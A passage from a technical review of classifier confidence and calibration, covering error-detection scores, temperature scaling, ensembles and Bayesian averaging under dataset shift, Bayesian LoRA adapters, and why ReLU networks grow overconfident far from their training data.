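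| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.30% | 8.14% | 8.13% | 8.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.02% | 6.70% | 7.24% | 7.69% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 28.9% | 26.9% | 27.3% | 28.2% |
| iWildCam (wildlife) | 6.23% | 5.26% | 5.35% | 5.35% |
| CAMELYON (tissue), shifted | 14.3% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 16.4% |

As the decision theory predicts, the largest averaged probability matched or slightly outperformed entropy in nearly every row, and mutual information never outperformed either. Averaging helped on five of the six test sets, though some of the improvement came from higher accuracy rather than better ranking.

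Jaeger and colleagues chose the AURC because it reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well the confidence score separates correct predictions from errors. The AUROC for detecting errors can improve when a method makes the classifier worse, if the extra errors are easy to spot. Their example is ConfidNet, which trains an additional component to estimate the probability of the true class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it had a better AUROC than the largest probability under dropout but a worse AURC, because dropout had made the classifier more accurate.

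Rounding can also distort the ranking of predictions by confidence. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent values extremely close to 1, so many very confident predictions are tied at exactly 1. In one experiment with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9% to 94.9%. A score computed directly from the logits could therefore look much better than the largest probability only because it avoids the rounding.

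More recent comparisons have mostly found the same. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) concludes from earlier evaluations that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones at detecting errors, although it cites a benchmark on medical images in which no score was best in every setting. In Gogulapati's experiment, the AUROC for detecting errors was 92.30% for the largest probability and 92.33% for entropy. A score based on how far an image's features were from the average for its predicted class reached 82.2%, and adding it to the other two lowered their combined AUROC from 92.35% to 88.1%. The experiment used a single network and a single dataset, so it is weak evidence about more sophisticated distance scores.

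Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, ran a much larger test, with five ImageNet classifiers on corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and unusually difficult natural images. For their main vision transformer, the largest probability detected errors with an average AUROC of 85.4%, compared with 80.2% for the largest logit. A logit of 10 means little unless we know whether the runner-up is 9 or 2, and softmax takes that gap into account. Their comparison did not include plain entropy or the margin.

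Shin and Kim nevertheless argue that the largest probability has a structural blind spot. The transformer's final layer receives 768 numbers describing the image. Near any given image, small changes to these numbers affect the confidence along only one direction and leave it almost the same along the other 767. But this is true of any smooth single-number score, including the one they propose. The blind spot matters only if the ignored directions contain information about errors.

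The CANARY method removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures how far an image is from correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It then combines this distance with the largest probability, which gets between 70% and 95% of the weight. Measured by excess AURC, the combination was at least as good as the largest probability alone in 382 of 385 tests.

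The improvement was usually small. Excess AURC fell from 5.82 to 5.78 percentage points for the transformer, and from 8.75 to 7.80 for EfficientNet-B4, whose original confidence scores ranked errors less well. If a network's probabilities were correct for every individual image, no extra score could improve the ranking, so even a small consistent gain shows that the probabilities leave out some relevant information. However, CANARY cannot detect a confident error on an image whose features look typical of the wrong class.

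## How well the scores match accuracy on familiar and shifted data

Chow's rule needs predictions made at 80% confidence to be right about 80% of the time. A single trained network is often overconfident or underconfident, depending on how it was trained. Averaging over a posterior usually lowers confidence, which improves calibration if the network was overconfident but can worsen it otherwise.

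### Why training produces overconfidence

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet.

The training loss explains much of this. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy by becoming more confident. Suppose a two-class network gives the right class a probability of 90% on every training image. It is also 90% confident on new images and right 90% of the time, so it is calibrated. Doubling all its logits raises its confidence to 98.8% without changing any of its answers. The training loss falls from 0.105 to 0.012, but the average loss on new images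 rises from 0.325 to 0.452 because the loss on each mistake grows from 2.3 to 4.4.

Late in one training run, Guo and colleagues saw the loss on CIFAR-100 test images get worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so stopping earlier would have given better probabilities but more mistakes. Calibration errors were larger in deeper and wider networks, in networks with less weight decay, and in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Guo and colleagues do not claim that these features cause the larger errors. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a mathematical analysis showing that excess parameters are not the only source of overconfidence.

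### Correcting it with one number

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before applying softmax:

p(y=c|x) = softmax(z/T)_c

The chosen temperature T gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled validation images that the network did not train on. Finding it takes a fraction of a second. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, confidence is 67% at T = 1, 51% at T = 2 and 87% at T = 0.5. Changing T does not change the top class, so accuracy stays the same.

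Guo and colleagues compared this with several more flexible corrections. One of them, matrix scaling, replaces each logit with its own weighted combination of all the logits. The table gives the ECE:

| Network and data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% | 13.24% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 25.49% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 1.00% |
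| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% | did not converge |

With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters to fit from 5,000 validation images, and it overfits badly. Guo and colleagues also tried a separate factor for each class. The fitted factors were nearly equal, which suggests that these networks were too confident by about the same factor for every class.

### Newer networks can be too cautious

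Newer image classifiers are not always overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six classifiers on ImageNet and found that the three newest designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, so its average confidence was about 77%. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a lower ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 1.6% and 2.1%, respectively.

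Newer training methods may be responsible. Label smoothing, for example, moves a little of each training label's probability to the wrong classes. If it moves 10%, a network that fits these labels perfectly will report 90% confidence even on images it always gets right. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. Rahaman and Thiery (2020) found in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* that networks trained this way are typically underconfident.

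Smaller specialist classifiers can also be underconfident. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), two networks fine-tuned on brain scans had an ECE of about 7%. This fell to about 2% with an average temperature of 0.62, which raises confidence because it is below 1.

Other current classifiers are still extremely confident. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, report a median confidence of 99.4% for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 and above 99.999% for a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10. The medians alone do not establish their claim that such classifiers are severely overconfident, because a network could be right nearly every time on the half of its inputs where it is most confident.

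### Why an average of calibrated networks is underconfident

Suppose several networks are each right 71% of the time, with an average confidence of 71%. The average confidence of their averaged prediction cannot exceed 71%, by the earlier inequality for the maximum. But their mistakes partly cancel, so the averaged classifier may be right 78% of the time. It is then underconfident by at least seven percentage points.

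Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, prove this formally. If the members and their average all have a mean confidence equal to their accuracy, the average's accuracy cannot exceed the members' mean accuracy. A calibrated average that is more accurate than its members therefore needs overconfident members. The samples in the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study fit this description, since their individual probabilities were often extreme and became moderate only when averaged.

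For two classes, Rahaman and Thiery also show how much the average changes. They define a score that is zero for a classifier whose probabilities are correct, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one:

D(p) = E[(y − p)²] − E[p(1 − p)]

Here p is the probability of the first class, and y is 1 if that class is correct and 0 otherwise. The first term is the actual squared error, and the second is the squared error expected if p were right. Averaging lowers D by twice the variance of the members' probabilities. If two networks give 0.9 and 0.7 for an input, the variance is 0.01, so that input contributes a reduction of 0.02. If every member has D = 0, the average is underconfident unless the members all give the same probabilities.

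Their experiment on CIFAR-100 shows how large the effect can be:

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Individual networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Average first, then temperature-scaled | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

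Averaging the original networks improved calibration because the networks were overconfident. Most early studies of ensembles used networks like these, which helps explain why people believe that averaging improves calibration in general. The average of the scaled networks had six times the ECE of a single scaled network, even though its log-likelihood was better.

Averaging more members can make calibration worse. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The ECE was 7.3% for one network, 12.4% for an average of four and 13.9% for an average of fifteen. SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout behaved similarly when trained with mixup on the full datasets. On CIFAR-100, averaging twenty samples raised the ECE from 3.3% to 5.5% for SWAG and from 4.9% to 9.1% for dropout.

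### Rescaling before or after averaging

Both papers therefore recommend fitting a temperature T to the averaged prediction instead of calibrating each member. One divides the logarithms of the averaged probabilities by T and applies softmax again. The best temperature in Rahaman and Thiery's experiments was always below 1, so it restored some of the confidence that averaging had removed. They suggest that cold posteriors may help for a related reason.

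Whether temperatures are applied before or after averaging matters less than whether they are chosen to suit the individual members or the averaged prediction. Rahaman and Thiery also tried applying one shared temperature to all members before averaging, chosen to give the averaged prediction the best score. This left the members slightly overconfident and worked about as well as rescaling afterwards. Wu and Gales found only small differences on CIFAR-100 between rescaling before and after averaging. Rescaling before gave an ECE of 1.88% for a wide ResNet and 2.08% for a 100-layer DenseNet, compared with 1.82% and 1.83% for rescaling after. Their members also did badly when each was calibrated on its own, so the temperatures they applied before averaging were probably chosen to suit the ensemble.

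Giving each member its own temperature also changes how much each network influences the average, so it can change the predicted class, as *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) points out. In Wu and Gales's experiments, this changed accuracy by at most 0.04 percentage points.

A comparison between averaging and a single network is fair only if rescaling is allowed for both. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) ranks ensembles above approximate Bayesian methods but notes that their advantage narrows once the individual members are calibrated. Borgohain, Ackermann and Loaiza-Maya (2022), in *Bayesian Neural Network Versus Ex-Post Calibration For Prediction Uncertainty*, compared variational averaging with three ways of rescaling an ordinary network on 20 small tabular datasets, all reduced to two classes.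 The Bayesian network had the best average rank for log-likelihood, but its advantage was clear only over isotonic regression, a flexible correction that overfits small samples. It was not significantly better than the other two corrections, or even the uncorrected network. These networks had just two hidden layers of four units, so the result is weak evidence about large classifiers.

### Corrupted and shifted images

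A blurred photograph of a cat still has a correct label, so calibration can be measured on it directly. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) did this by applying 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities to images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling worked well on mild corruption, but its calibration error rose sharply on stronger corruption. Ensembles of ten networks performed best under corruption, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help on moderate or strong corruption.

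Temperature scaling applies the same temperature T to every image, so it cannot adjust for blur. If blurring leaves the logits large but makes the predictions less accurate, the classifier will be overconfident even if T suited the validation images well. The members of an ensemble may disagree more about a blurred image, which lowers the confidence for that image.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar pattern in recent models that classify satellite images and other data about the Earth's surface. The table gives the change in ECE, in percentage points, at the mildest and most severe corruption levels. A negative number is an improvement.

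| Model | Temperature scaling, mild | Temperature scaling, severe | Ensemble, mild | Ensemble, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panopticon | +1.8 | +3.9 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| DOFA-Base | −1.7 | +5.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| OLMo-Base | −1.7 | −2.5 | −7.2 | −18.2 |

The ensemble did better than temperature scaling for all three models under severe corruption, though for two of them it improved only slightly on the original network.

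Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so at first it moves underconfident networks closer to calibration. Hekler and colleagues found that as corruption increased, ECE fell for the newer designs and rose for the older ones. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of test photographs, ECE likewise fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points for the newer designs and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 for the older ones. The newer designs improved because the shift offset their underconfidence, which does not show that they recognise unfamiliar images.

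Temperature scaling removes this safety margin. It increased EVA's calibration error by 1.8 points at the fourth corruption level and 3.4 points at the fifth. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports that, for chest X-rays, temperatures fitted on one hospital dataset gave no consistent improvement on another and raised the classifier's confidence in its wrong answers.

The best time to rescale an ensemble's confidence depends on the test data. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new scanners, locations and patient populations, and formed ensembles of three. Rescaling the members before averaging gave lower calibration errors on shifted data, while rescaling after averaging was better on familiar data in five of the eight tasks.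 This may be because averaging calibrated members produces underconfident predictions, which increases calibration error on familiar images but provides a safety margin against the overconfidence that shift causes.

Rescaling after averaging can still work well on shifted data. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, Rahaman and Thiery's plain ensemble had an ECE of 15.1%, and rescaling its averaged prediction cut this to 1.7%. They had trained on only 1,000 images with strong mixup, and the ensemble was apparently so underconfident that it remained underconfident on the noisy images. Their comparison on noisy images did not include rescaling the members before averaging, so their result does not contradict Roschewitz and colleagues.

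Roschewitz and colleagues also made temperature scaling more robust for single networks by adding photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the data used to fit T. Adding about 10% as many photographs as there were images in the validation set worked well. This improved calibration under shift on every dataset, but it often made calibration somewhat worse on familiar images and tended to harm ensembles. Averaging helped with every rescaling method, and ensembles built from large pretrained models were the best calibrated overall.

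### When an accurate posterior does worse

Ensembles and dropout did well in these tests. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples described earlier did not do better, although they approximate the posterior more closely. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, averaging their predictions gave 44% accuracy, against 69% for a point estimate, even though the average was over five percentage points more accurate than the point estimate on the original images.

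Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found the same weakness in smaller networks. When they added fog to handwritten digits or changed their brightness, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

Their explanation starts with pixels near the edge of the digit images, which are black in every training example. A hidden unit computes

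max(0, w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + b)

where x_i is the brightness of pixel i and w_i is its weight. If x_i is always zero, the product w_ix_i is zero too, and the training labels are equally probable whatever the value of w_i. Write W for all the other weights. If the prior treats w_i as independent of them, Bayes' theorem gives

p(w_i, W|D) ∝ p(D|W) p(W) p(w_i)

The data affect only W, so the posterior for w_i is the same as its prior. Each posterior sample therefore gives the pixel a random weight, which has no effect while the pixel is black. But noise or fog can brighten the pixel, and the network then multiplies its brightness by that random weight. For example, if 100 such pixels brighten from 0 to 0.5 and their weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.2, they add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the hidden unit's input.

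A point estimate avoids the problem because it uses the most probable value of w_i, which is zero under a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Weight decay moves the weight towards zero during training, so the pixel then has no effect on the network's output even when it lights up.

Averaging many samples does not cancel the noise, even though the random weights average to zero, because the network is not linear in its weights. If a hidden unit's input would otherwise be 0, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises its average output from 0 to 0.40. In models that are linear in their weights, the noise does cancel, and the average prediction equals the point estimate's.

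The problem with black pixels arises in any direction in which the training inputs never vary. For example, if two neighbouring pixels are always equal, like the equal inputs in the earlier mean-field example, the training data don't determine the difference between their weights. That difference stays random, and it affects the output when the two pixels differ in a test image. Convolutional layers have the same weakness for patterns that never vary within small patches of the image.

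Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to digit images along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The noise reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian average but hardly affected the point estimate. When they added noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were similarly robust. The theory also fits the results across corruptions, since Bayesian networks were most competitive when digits were rotated, sheared or shifted, which mostly preserves the relations between pixels.

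An ensemble avoids this problem because each member is close to a point estimate and has small weights in these directions. SWAG and dropout also stay close to ordinary training. A Laplace approximation over all layers keeps the full prior variance for weights that don't affect the training loss, so sampling whole networks from it should add the same noise. Linearising the network leaves the mean logits unchanged and makes the logits more uncertain, while last-layer Laplace keeps the first-layer weights fixed.

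It would be wrong to conclude that the exact posterior is computed badly here. The prior says that an edge pixel is as likely to matter as a central one, and black training pixels provide no evidence against this. A better prior is therefore the natural remedy. Izmailov and colleagues propose one called EmpCov for the weights of the first layer:

p(w) = N(0, αS + εI)

S is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, and ε is a small positive number. The prior is wide in directions where the inputs vary a lot, but its variance is only ε in directions where they never vary, so the samples have almost no random weight there. For convolutional layers, S is computed from small image patches instead of whole images. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

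EmpCov made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles in two of the main experiments, a fully connected network on digits and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10. It helped most with noise and with images from related datasets. It did little on its own for a convolutional network on digits, which also needed a prior that restricts the sum of the weights. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the posterior average still did worse than the point estimate. Cooling the posterior to a temperature of 1/100 helped with some kinds of noise but did not help significantly on average across the digit corruptions, and priors with heavier tails did not solve the problem either. Hidden units that never activate in training can cause a similar problem in later layers, which a prior on the first layer does not address.

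### Language models that choose among fixed answers

A language model gives a logit to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. For a multiple-choice question, we can keep only the logits of the answer letters and apply softmax to those. The model is then a classifier with perhaps four classes, and its largest probability is a confidence score, as it is for other classifiers.

According to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), Bayesian averaging is most likely to help in fine-tuning. Its benefit in pretraining is unclear because the data are so plentiful, and large pretrained models already seem reasonably calibrated. Fine-tuning tends to make calibration worse, especially on a small dataset that the model can fit almost perfectly.

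Researchers often fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while B and A at rank 8 contain 65,536 in total. A posterior over these adapter weights is much easier to work with than one over the whole model.

The 2023 paper's method, Laplace-LoRA, uses Kronecker-factored curvature to fit a Gaussian around a trained adapter at every layer. According to *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, Laplace-LoRA predicts by linearising the model, sampling logits, and averaging their softmax probabilities.

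Laplace-LoRA can use an adapter from any good fine-tuning method. BLoB (Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation), introduced in 2024, instead learns the distribution while it fine-tunes the model. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) makes a finished adapter Bayesian with no further training. Any method of this kind requires choosing how widely to scatter the samples, since too little scatter leaves the confidence unchanged and too much lowers accuracy. Another option is an ensemble of separately trained adapters, which needs far less storage than an ensemble of whole models because the members share the original weights.

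More recent work has reduced the computation needed to train a Bayesian adapter. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) borrows a structure from sparse Gaussian processes, which summarise a distribution over functions with a small number of variables. Ordinary LoRA is the limiting case in which the posterior uncertainty shrinks to zero. The method adds about 0.42 million parameters and takes about 1.2 times as long to train. In tests of common-sense reasoning, language modelling and mathematics on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, it reduced ECE by up to 84% and negative log-likelihood by up to 76%, with competitive accuracy on both familiar and shifted data.

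These are best cases, and a large fall in ECE is weak evidence that averaging is needed. Dividing the logits by a single temperature cut the ECE of Guo and colleagues' ResNet-110 by 92%. The task was different, but the result shows how much calibration error can come from logits that are too large. A convincing comparison would fit a temperature to both the ordinary adapter and the averaged one, then test them on questions unlike those used for fine-tuning. Averaging can help more there because it can lower confidence on some questions and not others. How far it does so depends partly on the prior, since a small fine-tuning set barely constrains many directions in the adapter weights.

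## A single network far from its training data

Blur and fog move an image only a short way from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that as an input moves farther away in almost any direction, an ordinary ReLU network's confidence approaches 100%, even though there is no training data there to justify it.

### Why confidence approaches 100%

A ReLU hidden unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once we fix which units are on, every layer computes weighted sums plus constants, and so does the network as a whole. The logit for class c is then

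z_c(x) = u_c·x + b_c

where u_c contains the slope of the logit in each input dimension and b_c is a constant. N hidden units have at most 2^N on/off patterns, and each pattern holds in one region of the input space. The network therefore divides the space into finitely many regions and is linear in each, apart from the constant. For example, a two-class network with one input and one hidden unit might have a logit gap of 0.5 × max(0, x), which is zero for negative x and 0.5x for positive x. Convolutions, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and pooling all preserve this property.

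Multiplying an input x by a growing number δ moves it along a ray away from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region never re-enters it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one of them.

In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and c is

z_k(δx) − z_c(δx) = δ(u_k − u_c)·x + b_k − b_c

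Let k be the class with the largest value of u_k·x. Its lead over every other class then grows in proportion to δ. Its softmax probability is

1 / [1 + Σ_{c≠k} exp(−(z_k − z_c))]

and every exponential in the sum shrinks towards zero, so the probability approaches 1.

With two classes and a gap of 0.5δ, confidence is 0.62 at δ = 1, 0.993 at δ = 10 and 0.99995 at δ = 20. The constants matter only near the origin. If the gap is 0.5δ − 3, the predicted probability is 92% for the other class at δ = 1, but 99.9% for class k by δ = 20.

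The proof does not use the training data, so it applies even to a network with random weights. But it assumes a single setting of the weights, and Kristiadi and colleagues show that averaging over a posterior can change the limit.

### When the theorem fails, and what does not fix it

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in any region. Two classes can then tie for the largest slope along a ray only if (u_k − u_c)·x is exactly zero, which is true for a negligible share of directions, so the result holds for "almost" every input. In the one-unit example, the condition fails for negative x, where the hidden unit is off, both logits are constant, and confidence stays at 50% however far the input moves.

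Hein and colleagues thought such a failure was hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, later found something like it in GOOD, a classifier trained to have low confidence throughout small neighbourhoods of unfamiliar images. When they moved away from CIFAR-100 images in random directions, most of the CIFAR-10 classifiers they tried reached maximal confidence, including some that had been uncertain about the original images. GOOD stayed uncertain because all the units in its last hidden layer switched off. But it was only about 87% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% for an ordinary network, and it isn't guaranteed to stay uncertain in every direction.

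Temperature scaling does not remove the effect. Dividing a gap of 0.5δ by T means the input must be T times farther away to get the same confidence. A rejection threshold also fails. With a threshold of 99.9%, the classifier in the two-class example accepts every input beyond about δ = 14, or about δ = 55 at a temperature of 4.

A rule that rejects inputs whose logit gaps are much larger than any in the training data would catch these inputs once they are far enough from that data, but it would miss those at intermediate distances, where the gaps are still of ordinary size. Hein and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in concluding that no technique based on the network's output can identify such inputs.

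### Networks that become uncertain far away

Softmax alone does not cause the problem. A radial-basis network computes its logits from the distances between the input and the training points x_l:

z_c(x) = Σ_l α_cl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from all the training points, every exponential is close to zero. All the logits are then nearly equal, and confidence approaches 1/C.

Hein and colleagues also work out how far is far enough. Let A be the largest value of Σ_l |α_rl − α_cl| for any two classes r and c. Every probability is within ε of 1/C if the squared distance to the nearest training point is at least

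(1/γ) log[A / log(1 + Cε)]

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, all the probabilities are between 9% and 11% beyond a distance of 2.64. Making A ten times larger raises this distance only to 3.04.

They left it as an open problem to get a similar guarantee for neural networks. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, did so by mixing a ReLU classifier's probabilities with a uniform distribution:

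p(y=c|x) = q(x) softmax(z)_c + (1 − q(x))/C

Here q(x) is the estimated probability that the input comes from the same source as the training data. They calculate it from two density models, one for the training images and one for a large collection of varied images. Each model is a sum of Gaussians. The Gaussians for the varied images are wider, so that model's density is larger far from the training data.

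Suppose each model is a single one-dimensional Gaussian centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for familiar inputs and 2 for varied ones, and the two sources are equally likely. At x = 4, q is about 0.005. Even if the ReLU classifier is 100% confident there, a ten-class mixture is only 10.4% confident.

Meinke and colleagues instead compute q with a second ReLU network whose final layer has only negative weights. The network's hidden units never output negative numbers, and as the input moves farther out in almost any direction, at least one of their outputs keeps growing. The negative weights make the score fall as that output grows, so q goes to zero. The resulting classifier was 95.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, the same as an ordinary one.

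However, the guarantee far from the training data did little to help detect realistic unfamiliar images. Meinke and colleagues compared their method with a classifier trained to be uncertain about varied photographs but without the second network. Their method had an AUROC of 98.3% on house numbers, against 97.3% for the classifier, and 89.8% on CIFAR-100 images, against 91.1%.

### Images cannot be arbitrarily far away

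The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but a pixel's brightness is usually between 0 and 1. The theorem applies more directly to measurements with no fixed maximum, such as an object's weight, which is a thousand times too large if someone enters it in grams instead of kilograms.

Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. After they clipped the scaled images back to the valid pixel range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least about 99% of them.

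At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to their maximum, leaving the images mostly white with darker specks. The theorem does not predict high confidence on such images, but the experiment shows that valid images can produce it too. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) used simple synthetic images to test methods for detecting unfamiliar images. They designed these tests to expose weaknesses that might matter in situations such as a camera failure. Many methods performed poorly, especially ones that did well on natural photographs.

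### Training on noise

For bounded inputs, Hein and colleagues propose training the network to be uncertain about noise. Half of each training batch is labelled images and half is noise images. They make the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast. The loss on a noise image is the logarithm of the network's confidence, which is lowest when all classes have equal probability. They call the method confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA).

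A stronger version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), looks for the worst case near each noise image. It takes 40 small steps that raise the network's confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, and then penalises the confidence on the altered image. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
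| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Networks trained with CEDA recognised the noise but failed when someone searched near it for a confident error. Those trained with ACET withstood a search five times as long as the one used in training. Neither method reduced the classifier's accuracy. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ACET cut the share of house-number images accepted from 78% to 12%.

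The lack of improvement on CIFAR-100 and images of classrooms is a serious limitation. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images resemble the training images in structure. The result also depends on the training set, since ACET reduced average confidence on classrooms from 72% to 15% for a network trained on house numbers.

ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so the theorem applies to them. Hein and colleagues could always reach 99.9% confidence by scaling noise images, though the median scaling factor they needed for CIFAR-10 rose from 8.1 to 45.3 with ACET. It rose to 3 × 10¹⁵ for handwritten digits but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. After they clipped the scaled images, the share with confidence above 95% fell to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and to zero for CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits, but it was still 50% for house numbers.

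### Normalising the features

Many transformers normalise their features just before the layer that computes the logits. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the features, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that this division is nonlinear, whereas batch normalisation can be replaced with a linear operation after training. A ReLU network therefore remains piecewise linear with batch normalisation but not with layer normalisation.

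Suppose the last two features are 3δ and δ. Their mean is 2δ and their standard deviation is δ, so the normalised features are 1 and −1 at any distance. If the final layer turns these into a logit gap of 5, confidence is 99.3% whether δ is 1 or a million. Normalisation stops confidence from growing with distance, but does not lower it for very large inputs.

More generally, if no two logits can differ by more than B, confidence is highest when the top logit is B above all the others. This gives

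max_c p(y=c|x) ≤ 1 / [1 + (C − 1)e^(−B)]

| Largest possible logit gap B | Limit with 10 classes | Limit with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.3% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 95.7% |
| 20 | 99.999998% | 99.9998% |

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) shows that the length of the normalised feature vector is at most the largest learned scale times the square root of the number of features, plus the length of the shift. With 768 features, a scale of 1 and no shift, this bound is 27.7. If the difference between two classes' weight vectors has length 1 and the classes have equal constants, their logits could differ by up to 27.7, and the limit on confidence would be too close to 100% to matter.

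Some language models limit their logits directly. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a Google model whose final logits lie between −30 and 30, so B is 60. With its vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, the highest possible confidence is about 2 × 10⁻²¹ below 1. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model that keeps its logits between 0 and 23 to make training more stable. Even with a vocabulary as large as Gemma 2's, that range would allow a confidence of up to 99.997%.

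### What the theorems about normalisation prove

Naim and colleagues prove that a transformer's predictions stay within fixed limits on all inputs if its output layer takes normalised features as input. Normalisation earlier in the network is not enough, because residual connections can carry large values past it. Their theorem concerns a single numerical prediction, but the same argument applies to each logit.

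Their experiments show that the limit on predictions is a poor guide to accuracy. They trained transformers to work out a function from example points. For straight lines, multiplying the range of possible coefficients by ten raised the mean squared error from 0.000009 to 27. A transformer trained without the final normalisation had no such limit, but its error still rose to 36.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence by gradient descent on squared error. With ReLU units and no layer normalisation, the output averaged over random initialisations grows without bound for some training sets as the input moves away from the data. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps this average bounded for every finite training set.

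Even without the theorem, any such network with fixed weights has bounded outputs, because everything it computes passes through the normalisation. The theorem adds a bound that depends on the training data instead of the final weights. Ziomek and colleagues show that this bound requires an assumption about training, since other weights that fit the data equally well can give arbitrarily large outputs. Their theorem does not cover classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

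In one test by Ziomek and colleagues, networks predicted a structural property of proteins larger than any in the training set. Layer normalisation raised the share of variance explained from 31% to 50%. But they warn that limited outputs can still be wrong, since the correct prediction sometimes continues a trend.

Layer normalisation can also affect confidence on ordinary inputs. Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation in each normalisation layer of GPT-2 with a constant and fine-tuned the model to compensate. The medium-sized version became more overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose to 0.034.

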